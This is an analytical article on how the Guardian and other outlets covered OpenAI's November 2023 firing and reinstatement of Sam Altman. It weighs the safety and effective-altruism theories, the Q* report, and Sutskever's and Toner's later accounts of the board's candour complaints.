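# The Guardian's coverage of Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI, November 2023

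## The firing, the return and what the Guardian published

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its co-founder and chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them, but no example. Over the next five days OpenAI had two interim chief executives, Microsoft offered Altman a job, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman agreed to return under a different board.

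The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, and the Observer, at that time its Sunday sister, covered Altman's firing and return from the first evening, in news reports, opinion columns, an explainer, an editorial and a podcast. Their writers had to explain why a company with a very unusual legal structure had fired him, when the people who made the decision would not say.

### How OpenAI was set up

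OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a commercial arm to raise money, while trying not to give investors control. By November 2023 the nonprofit sat at the top of a chain of companies that ended in a capped-profit subsidiary, whose investors could earn only up to a fixed limit. Altman ran the business, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss him. Microsoft was the main outside investor. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* put Microsoft's stake at 49%, with no seat on the nonprofit's board.

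Microsoft got very little notice of the firing. In an ordinary company, an owner with a stake that large would expect to hear about a plan to sack the chief executive, and could probably stop it. OpenAI's directors, however, had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do a wide range of tasks at or above human level, benefits humanity. At least on paper, that mission came before investors' returns.

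The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any director by written consent, without a formal meeting or any warning. Removing Altman therefore required four votes, so if he and Brockman would not vote for it, all four of the others had to. VentureBeat counted exactly four directors behind the firing. Three more directors had left the board earlier in 2023, and if they had stayed, the removal would have required five votes.

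The commentary also refers repeatedly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement treats catastrophe from AI as a leading concern. It was unfamiliar enough to general readers that Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), a 30 November look back at the coverage, described it.

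### From 17 to 22 November, day by day

Most of what the public knows about the firing itself first came from an account Brockman posted on X. Dan Milmo, the Guardian's global technology editor, retold it in *Disrupted Figurehead's exit plunges AI sector into chaos* (2023). On the Thursday night, Sutskever invited Altman to a video call at midday on Friday, where he told Altman that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. Brockman, who was not on the call, learned minutes later that he was losing his board seat but could stay at the company, and he quit. OpenAI published the news in a blog post titled "OpenAI announces leadership transition", and the board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Three senior researchers also resigned, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

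On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's reinstatement. Milmo (2023), in *Investors in OpenAI push for surprise return of sacked CEO*, wrote that Microsoft was among them and that OpenAI was "optimistic" it could get him back. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman were negotiating at OpenAI's offices, and Murati wanted to rehire both.

Late on Sunday the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) described him as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days and cited a report that Sutskever told the staff the news. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) noted that Shear had publicly backed a "slowdown" in AI development on safety grounds. Shortly before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would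 join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, OpenAI staff addressed a letter to the four remaining directors, one of whom, Sutskever, signed it himself. *We will all quit unless Altman is reinstated, warn OpenAI staff* (Milmo and Montgomery, 2023) quoted the letter at some length. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", demanded that they resign and bring Altman back, and said they might follow him to Microsoft.

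By Wednesday 22 November, British time, the two sides had agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation into his conduct. Fortune (2023) reported that on 29 November OpenAI formally reinstated Altman, returned Murati to her old post and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

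### What the Guardian published, and where its facts came from

Blake Montgomery and Dani Anguiano wrote the Guardian's first news report, *OpenAI fires co-founder and CEO Sam Altman for allegedly lying to company board* (2023), on 17 November. John Naughton, the Observer's technology columnist, followed with an opinion column. Milmo wrote the story about the investors for Monday 20 November's paper, and he and Montgomery wrote the report on the staff letter for the next day's. Milmo also wrote an explainer and the analysis that the Guardian Weekly, the group's international magazine, reprinted in its 24 November issue. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, wrote an opinion piece on what the upheaval meant for the race to build AI.

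After the deal was done, the paper turned to explaining the week. Its Thursday briefing newsletter covered the subject on 23 November. The same day, the paper published *'Huge egos are in play'* (2023), an article on the firing and rehiring that New York University's Stern business school lists on a press page beside the name of its researcher Paul M. Barrett. The other follow-ups from those days were a news report on Q*, an OpenAI research project that some accounts linked to the firing; a long reconstruction titled "Sacking, revolt, return"; an editorial on the new board; and an episode of the daily podcast Today in Focus. In the podcast episode, *He's back*, Montgomery discussed what the corporate drama revealed about the future of AI.

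San Francisco is eight hours behind London, and the Guardian's Monday print edition was out of date by the time British readers opened it. It reported that Altman was on his way back, but the board had since hired Shear, and Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman. The print story still proved closer to the outcome than Axios's report, which concluded from Shear's appointment that Altman would not be returning. He returned about two days later. The Guardian Weekly ran a headline about the exit of OpenAI's figurehead on an issue dated two days after Altman's return.

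Little of the hard news in these pieces seems to have originated with the Guardian. The directors had still not commented publicly when Milmo and Montgomery wrote on Monday, so reporters relied on the candour statement, posts by people on Altman's side, and one another's work. Milmo took his sequence of Friday's events from Brockman, whom he credited and quoted from X. He credited the word "optimistic" in the investors' story to the Information, a subscription technology news site, and attributed the pressure from Microsoft to "reports". The Guardian also drew on the news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press and on the magazine Wired. Its own contribution was mostly selecting and explaining the news, along with the comment it commissioned.

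That is a normal way to cover a closed company, and the outlets mostly attribute what they borrowed, but it makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems. The Information was also first to report Shear's appointment. VentureBeat relied on that report, while Axios credited it but also had its own source. Brockman was hardly a neutral witness, since he had just lost his board seat and resigned in protest. For several days readers had a detailed account of the firing from his side and a single sentence from the other, though his timeline has held up well enough.

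### Counting the signatures

Staff kept signing the letter throughout Monday, and the Guardian updated its count as they did. An early version of its story reported 550 signatories out of about 700 employees, or 79%. Axios reported more than 500 out of 700-plus the same day. By the time the print edition closed, Milmo and Montgomery were reporting "more than 600" of 700, or at least 86%. Later Guardian pieces reported that nearly all of the 700 had signed. The now-standard count is about 745 out of 770, or 97%.

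As far as anyone can tell, each count was correct when it appeared, and the number rose because people kept signing. The figure of 700 employees is too low, because 745 signed the letter. The Guardian's late count is the best one to quote for the size of the revolt, and any earlier count should be given with its time.

In the print story's headline, the staff declare that they will all quit, which is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The signatories had written that they "may choose to resign", and Milmo and Montgomery reported this correctly in their opening paragraphs, writing that staff "might" walk out. Signing a letter that says "may" is much less risky than resigning, particularly when most colleagues sign too, so the signatures are weaker evidence of how many people would have gone to Microsoft.

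Further down, the Guardian more loosely calls Microsoft OpenAI's "biggest shareholder". Microsoft's stake was in the capped-profit subsidiary. Nobody held shares in the nonprofit that fired Altman, so Nadella could not vote the directors out and had to bargain.

### "Allegedly lying"

The headline on the first report has a different fault. It uses "allegedly" to attribute the charge of lying to someone else, but on 17 November the board had not publicly made that charge. The directors did not use "lying", "lied" or any wording that necessarily means it. A chief executive can fail to be candid by saying false things, but also by leaving things out, telling the board late, or telling different directors different parts of a story. The candour statement could refer to any of these, and the directors did not specify which they meant.

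An editor probably added "allegedly" to the headline after publication. The web address of one syndicated copy includes "lying" but not "allegedly", and such addresses often preserve a headline's first wording. Any such change happened quickly, because the full headline, including "allegedly", was on an Italian university's mailing list by 9.24 the next morning.

The word in the headline was a reasonable guess about what the directors privately believed, but it was presented as the reason for the firing. The choice is understandable because "not consistently candid" is lawyers' English, a headline has room for only a dozen words, and most readers who saw the phrase that Friday evening probably interpreted it the same way. Milmo was more careful in the days that followed. In both the investors' story and the analysis, he quoted the board's own words about candour and let readers interpret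 them.

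## Was the firing about AI safety?

Over the first weekend, most speculation about the reason for the board's statement on Altman's candour centred on safety. The theory was that Altman was releasing AI products faster than the directors thought wise, and that they had used their unusual powers to stop him.

### The case for a safety firing

AI safety was a good guess based on what outsiders knew that week. The nonprofit's mission gave the directors reasons for removing a very successful chief executive that an ordinary board would not have. A group of OpenAI researchers had also left in 2021 to start Anthropic, over what looked like the same issue. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* repeated the common belief that the directors thought OpenAI was taking too few precautions, but added that they had never clearly explained their reasons.

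Reporters found signs of a similar argument among the people who had stayed. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described it in the Atlantic. The programmer Simon Willison recommended their article in his blog post *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, and thought it strongly supported the theory that the firing came from deep disagreements between people who wanted to get products to market and people who wanted cautious research. On 20 November, Fortune (2023) put Altman in a "faster" camp and Sutskever in a "slower and safer" one, but said Altman's secretive plan for an AI-chip venture was another possible trigger. The Economist had also heard rumours about both the disagreement over speed and Altman's outside ventures.

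Shear's appointment seemed to suggest that the board wanted to slow AI development. In September he had said he would cut its pace from a ten to a two. DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) highlighted a podcast in which he discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and said, "I buy his doom argument."

All of this evidence is circumstantial. The board's statement did not mention safety, and people in a company can argue for years about how fast to move without that being why the chief executive loses his job.

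### Two directors and effective altruism

The rest of the case was about who the directors were, and in particular about Toner and McCauley.

Toner once led a local group, Effective Altruism Melbourne, and had spoken at the movement's conferences. She later worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement and the biggest funder of AI safety work. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, a hostile opinion piece that listed the most such connections, quoted a profile that said she helped Open Philanthropy expand its grants from $10 million a year to over $200 million. By the same account, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, her employer in 2023, started with nearly $100 million from Open Philanthropy.

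McCauley sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, the charity that ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. She and Toner were both on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

Toner took over her OpenAI board seat from Holden Karnofsky, one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million in its early years. Karnofsky was married to one of Anthropic's founders, which later made it easier to suspect the board of favouring a competitor.

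These two directors had real and fairly deep ties to the movement. Semafor, a news start-up, went further and counted D'Angelo as a third director with "deep ties" to it. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, examined Semafor's evidence and found that D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Semafor also wrote that D'Angelo had echoed the movement's concerns about AI, but linked to no examples. On the movement's main online forum, Toner's name appeared 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's never. Sutskever did believe that AI could be an existential threat, but Obsolete pointed out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had also worried about superintelligent machines, and that nobody would call them effective altruists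 for that reason.

Membership of the effective altruism movement can explain at most two of the four votes against Altman. The other two came from D'Angelo and Sutskever, both co-founders of technology companies worth billions. Anyone who blames effective altruism for the firing has to explain why they voted with the other two, and The Daily Beast did so only by stretching the ideology to cover all four directors "to varying degrees".

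### A thin theme in the Guardian

A Guardian reader could easily have missed all this. The paper did not mention effective altruism in its first report, its reports on the staff letter and Q*, or its editorial on the new board.

Other publications made it a main theme. On the Monday after the firing, Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter ran a piece under a headline that blamed the movement for nothing outright but called the affair a "black eye" for it. Its author, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared OpenAI with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's most famous donor and was by then awaiting sentence for fraud. Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase,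 who wrote that "if" this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.)

The investor Vinod Khosla, in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece for the Information, called effective altruism the directors' "religion" without qualification. He disclosed that he had invested in OpenAI.

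The Economist was more detached, presenting the firing as the most dramatic sign yet of a split between "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, and "boomers", who want AI development to speed up. It placed Altman between the two because he had asked for regulation while building ever more powerful models. It also noted that the split followed commercial lines, with companies in the lead tending to favour strict rules and those catching up tending to prefer open-source software. The article explains the industry well, but it does not connect any OpenAI director with effective altruism, and its evidence about the firing is rumour.

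The Guardian did not report that two of the four directors who fired Altman had worked in a movement with strong views on AI risk. This was public information that could have helped readers. But the paper's news reports also avoided assuming a director's motive from her CV. Several of its competitors made that assumption within three days.

### Toner's paper

One event before the firing seemed to connect safety, effective altruism and Anthropic. In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues at her think tank, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. *Decoding Intentions* centers on the costly signal, a statement or action that makes the sender lose something if they don't follow through. Such a signal is better evidence of intent than a promise that is easy to break.

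The paper used OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and the tests it had gone through. Researchers liked the card, but Toner and her co-authors thought it had done less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the success of ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something about as capable. Toner and her co-authors counted this delay as a costly signal, since Anthropic could not recover what it gave up by waiting. They also credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere.

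This was mild by the standards of AI criticism, and the paper even offered OpenAI an excuse. Many of the company's customers were already using the model behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI had presumably seen no need for such detailed testing. But Toner, an OpenAI director, had co-written the paper, and Altman objected. According to Capital Brief's *I love you all (except for you)*, he believed the paper criticised OpenAI while being generous to its competitor, and he pushed for Toner to leave the board. In the 2024 interview covered by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said Altman had lied to other directors to get her out.

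The dispute over Toner's paper is weaker evidence that the board fired Altman over safety than it seems. The paper was about safety, but the quarrel was over whether a director could criticise the company in public, and then over Altman's response. His campaign against Toner also gave the other three directors who wanted him out a reason to hurry that was unrelated to AI risk, because if he had replaced her with an ally, there would no longer have been four votes to remove him.

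### What the denials are worth

People inside or close to OpenAI started denying the safety explanation the day after the firing. They were not equally well placed to know.

The first denial was a leaked internal memo, reported on the Saturday, that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote after talking to the directors. As quoted in Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*, he ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not a director and the firing had surprised him, so his account of the board's reasons is second-hand. He was also trying to calm staff and customers, who would have been alarmed by a safety problem.

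Shear's denial is the most quoted. When he took over, he wrote on X that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He had joined after the firing and knew only what the directors had told him. In the same post he promised an independent investigation into how the company had got to this point, which suggests that he did not think he had the whole story. He also had a motive to play down a safety dispute, since staff were in revolt and he had investors to reassure. He added that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". Still, his views on AI risk gave him less reason than most to play down a safety motive, and he could have defended a firing over safety more easily than one with no public explanation.

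Shear's sentence excludes a quarrel over, say, whether to release a particular model, but the word "specific" means it doesn't exclude a general loss of trust in how Altman handled safety.

OpenAI's statement that "None of our board members are effective altruists" often appears beside these two, but a spokesperson gave it to VentureBeat before the board acted, so it is not evidence of why the board fired Altman. The spokesperson added that the "non-employee board members" were not effective altruists either, which covered Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. OpenAI could have found out where its directors had worked, and the statement is defensible only if "effective altruist" means someone who uses the label. Obsolete, which otherwise defended the movement against the charge of causing the debacle, dismissed the statement outright because Toner and McCauley had such extensive ties to effective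 altruism.

Toner was one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, so she knew the board's reasons first-hand. After stepping down, she wrote that the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Fortune (2023) quoted this denial on 7 December. By then, she also had a reputation to protect from critics like Khosla.

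An unnamed person familiar with the board's thinking gave Axios an account that fits all of this. The person said a majority of the directors had come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid with them. They thought their main job was to see that OpenAI developed ever more capable AI safely, and they could not do that without trusting what he told them. The person also said that no single incident had led to the firing and that there had been no massive recent leap in AI capability.

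On this account, the directors cared so much about candour because of safety, but they did not fire Altman for his position in an argument about safety. The two issues overlapped in places. A later retelling, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, includes skipped safety reviews among the things the board believed he had not been candid about. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar distinction when Taylor and Summers, two of the new directors, defended OpenAI in 2024 by citing an outside law firm's review of the firing. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he objected that they were rebutting a claim the old board had never made, because it had complained about candour and not about an immediate danger.

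### The Q* report

The safety explanation resurfaced just after Altman agreed to return. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, including concern that OpenAI was commercialising advances before understanding the consequences.

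The discovery was apparently connected with Q*. One source said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain maths problems at about the level of a schoolchild, and that some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. Even school-level maths could be significant because the chatbots of 2023 worked by predicting the next word, and could answer the same question differently each time. A maths problem has one right answer, so a model that reliably finds it may be doing something closer to reasoning. The Information reported separately that the speed of the work had alarmed some safety researchers, and that Q* could solve basic problems it had not seen before, which would mean it was not just repeating memorised answers.

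Reuters said that it had not seen the letter and that the researchers who wrote it had not replied to its reporters. Its sources did not say what danger the letter described, and Reuters could not verify what Q* could do. It was also unclear whether OpenAI had confirmed that the project and the letter existed. One source said that a message from Murati to staff acknowledged both, but a spokesperson said that the message only told staff about certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

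On 16 November, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that "in the last couple weeks" he had been in the room as OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". The board fired him the next day. The timing is weak evidence that the two events were connected, because chief executives of AI companies often hint at breakthroughs, but it made the story very appealing.

The Guardian's article of 23 November combined the two reports and credited both. It added a comment from Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who said that a language model able to do maths would be a breakthrough. Rogoyski had no access to the system and was judging only its description. The article also quoted Shear's denial, so a careful reader could see that the safety theory was disputed. It contained no new evidence that the letter existed or that any director had acted on it.

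A Guardian editorial called the idea of a breakthrough "fanciful". Scepticism was reasonable, since the published evidence fell far short of showing a threat to humanity. It consisted of a few anonymous people's descriptions of a system that could do primary-school maths and of a letter that no reporter had read.

The claim about the firing soon lost support. The Verge, a technology news site, reported that a source denied the board had ever received such a letter. By 30 November, Columbia Journalism Review noted that sources had cast doubt on the theory, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* mentioned reports refuting it. No director has publicly given Q* as a reason for removing Altman.

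In July 2024 the news agency reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. That September the company released the result as o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its previous model, GPT-4o. Other leading AI companies soon built reasoning models of their own. So the researchers who got excited about school maths were right that it was the start of something important, and on this point the editorial's word "fanciful" now looks wrong. It is a fairer description of the idea that OpenAI had found something in November 2023 that was about to endanger everyone.

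### The "coup by effective altruists"

In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Chris Lehane, a political strategist then advising Altman, had portrayed the firing as a coup by effective altruists. Lehane had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later ran policy at Airbnb. The report is evidence that part of the safety story came from Altman's side.

The line was effective because so much of it was true. A reporter could look up Toner and McCauley, find Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures in their biographies, and feel that the tip had checked out, though this confirmed only their employment history. The claim about why they voted as they did rested on the source's word, and when the source was anonymous, readers could not tell whether he or she was working for Altman. As Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted, effective altruism's reputation had collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's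 fortunes the year before, so the label did damage without evidence that the directors had done anything wrong.

None of this proves that Lehane was behind any particular article. The directors' ties were public record, and many people in Silicon Valley already disliked effective altruism. Armstrong and Khosla attacked the board under their own names. The board's side also used anonymity, and the person who told Axios that the issue was trust had an equally obvious interest in being believed. But that account matched what the directors had said on the record on the first day, and Toner later repeated its main point under her own name. No one who took part in the vote gave the coup story comparable support.

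## Ilya Sutskever and the complaint about candour

Sutskever helped to fire Altman on a Friday, and by Monday he had signed a letter calling for the board, himself included, to resign. He was a co-founder, director and chief scientist of OpenAI. Since that summer, he and the researcher Jan Leike had led a team working on how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Some Guardian readers would have recognised him from a video the paper had published on 2 November, two weeks before the firing, in which he predicted that AI would solve today's problems and create new ones.

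The Guardian reported Sutskever's part in both the firing and the staff letter. On 20 November, the day he signed the letter, he wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

The Guardian could not explain whether Sutskever had led the move against Altman or had only delivered the news, what he had against Altman, or why he had changed sides over a weekend. According to Brockman's timeline, Sutskever delivered the news, but the timeline did not cover how the directors had reached their decision. Sutskever did not say whether he regretted the decision because his reasons were wrong or because it turned out badly.

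Most of the answers came out through a lawsuit Elon Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024. Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, alleged that the company had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. His lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and OpenAI's wanted to show that the old board had been careless, so both sides questioned Sutskever closely about November 2023. He gave a deposition in October 2025 and testified at the trial in May 2026. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits, and no court has decided whether Altman misled anyone.

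### The memos

Sutskever said in his deposition, parts of which are online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left and most of the remaining board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He then talked to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and one or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots.

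Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it to the three outside directors in a form that would disappear, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He told Musk's lawyer that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

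Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had collected evidence for about a year. The deposition suggests that he thought about the matter for a year or more but collected evidence for a much shorter time, since the directors asked for screenshots only after the discussions had begun.

Accounts of the memos' length also differ. The New Yorker, which reviewed them for its April 2026 article, described some seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with explanatory text. The other figure, 52 pages, covers only the memo on Altman. Sutskever wrote a second memo, on Brockman, and the magazine was describing the whole collection, so both figures are probably right. The Brockman memo would then be about 18 pages long, though Sutskever did not give its length in his testimony.

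The memo on Altman was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap. He also did not speak to several other people named in the memo who could have confirmed or corrected its stories. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He conceded that he had only thought he knew the facts of one episode, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

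That episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Peters (2026) reported Murati's sworn, recorded testimony that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, got a different answer, and sent the model to the panel. The New Yorker quoted Kwon's Slack reply to her, in which he said he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

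Murati's account is first-hand and Kwon's message supports it, which makes this one of the best-documented items in the memo. But Altman made the statement to an executive, while the board's public complaint was about what he told the board. Murati also did not reach Sutskever's conclusion. According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, she testified that Altman was at times deceptive, but that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

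### Why he changed sides

Sutskever badly misjudged how the staff would react to losing Altman. He testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Over the weekend the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply makes some sense for a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity rather than to its own survival. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

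Sutskever testified that he also learned that weekend of a proposal from Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which side had made the first approach. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive and a former OpenAI research leader. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

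Meanwhile, Altman's allies were appealing to Sutskever in person. The New Yorker reported that Brockman's wife, Anna, approached him at the office and pleaded with him to reconsider. Sutskever said in both his deposition and at the trial that he backed Altman's return because he believed OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

Sutskever had a large financial interest in the company's survival. He denied having worried about his shares that weekend, and in the deposition he followed his lawyer's instructions not to say what they had been worth. At the trial he put his stake at about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both interests gave him a reason to soften his testimony about Altman, so the accusation of lying is somewhat more credible because he stood by it.

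He regretted the result, then, but WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that he still defended the reason for the firing, saying that an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". He called the board's process rushed and inexperienced, and said the board had accepted poor legal advice. Anyone who read his November 2023 post as an admission that the charges were false was mistaken, though that was a natural reading.

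### What the directors had seen for themselves

Toner made the board's best case, which does not depend on Sutskever's memo, in a May 2024 episode of the podcast The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied to them outright. She gave three examples besides his campaign to remove her from the board.

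Toner's first example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, testified at the trial that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release without any communication to it. Zilis is close to Musk, who is the father of four of her children, but her account matches Toner's. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, using a model many customers already had, and Altman could reasonably have thought it too minor for the board. If so, he misjudged what directors need to know, which is different from lying to them.

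The OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in other AI businesses, is a more serious matter. Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned it, while he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Even so, directors need to know about such arrangements to decide which of their colleagues are independent.

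Her last example was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which kept the directors from judging how well those processes worked. She gave no details on the podcast, but The New Yorker later supplied some. At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users adapt the model to particular tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked her if she knew about a "breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in hours of briefing. TechCrunch's *Elon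 Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, which identified the model as GPT-4, counted the Indian release among the red flags that led to the firing.

Toner's argument rests on the incidents taken together, and none of them has to be a sacking offence by itself. She said Altman always had an innocent explanation, and each could be true. But he was the board's main source of information about the company, and after enough of these explanations the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". A board cannot supervise a chief executive whose word it cannot rely on, however well the company is doing. In October 2023 two executives, almost certainly Sutskever and Murati, also told the directors that they could not trust Altman and sent screenshots as evidence.

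This is a good argument, but the directors never tested it by putting the incidents to Altman before they fired him. Toner's reason was that he would have done everything in his power to undermine the board as soon as he suspected anything. Secrecy was sensible if he was as manipulative as they believed, but it also ensured that nobody would find out in time if he was merely careless or if Murati and Sutskever had misread him.

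### Altman's answer

Altman denies that he is dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his interviews with the New Yorker, he attributed much of the criticism to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. That would account for a fair amount of what the memo describes, since a manager who hates disappointing people can end up telling two of them different things without planning to deceive either.

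The magazine interviewed more than a hundred people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business, and most of them took a harsher view. It also obtained more than two hundred pages of documents related to Amodei, including notes he kept for years on Altman and Brockman. In one episode from 2019, Amodei found that a deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with another company, which undercut a promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a safer competitor that was close to AGI. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei was still adding to his notes after he left to run one of OpenAI's main competitors, so for at least part of that time he had a motive to think badly of Altman.

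The New Yorker found no single piece of conclusive evidence in either man's papers. The papers record what the two men saw as many small deceptions and manipulations, most of which could be dismissed individually. Sue Yoon, another former director, offered a milder explanation. She thought Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" but someone who could talk himself into believing his own sales pitches. That might clear him of intent to deceive, but it would not have helped the board much, because a sincere chief executive who is often wrong about what has been approved is also hard to supervise.

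On a tense call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call recalled him saying, "I can't change my personality." One director took this to mean that he lied and would not stop. Altman told the magazine that he did not recall saying it, and that he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force.

Taylor, OpenAI's present chairman, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". His opinion deserves some weight because he has worked with Altman for longer than the five days of the crisis, but he was also one of the people Altman wanted on the new board.

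### The WilmerHale review

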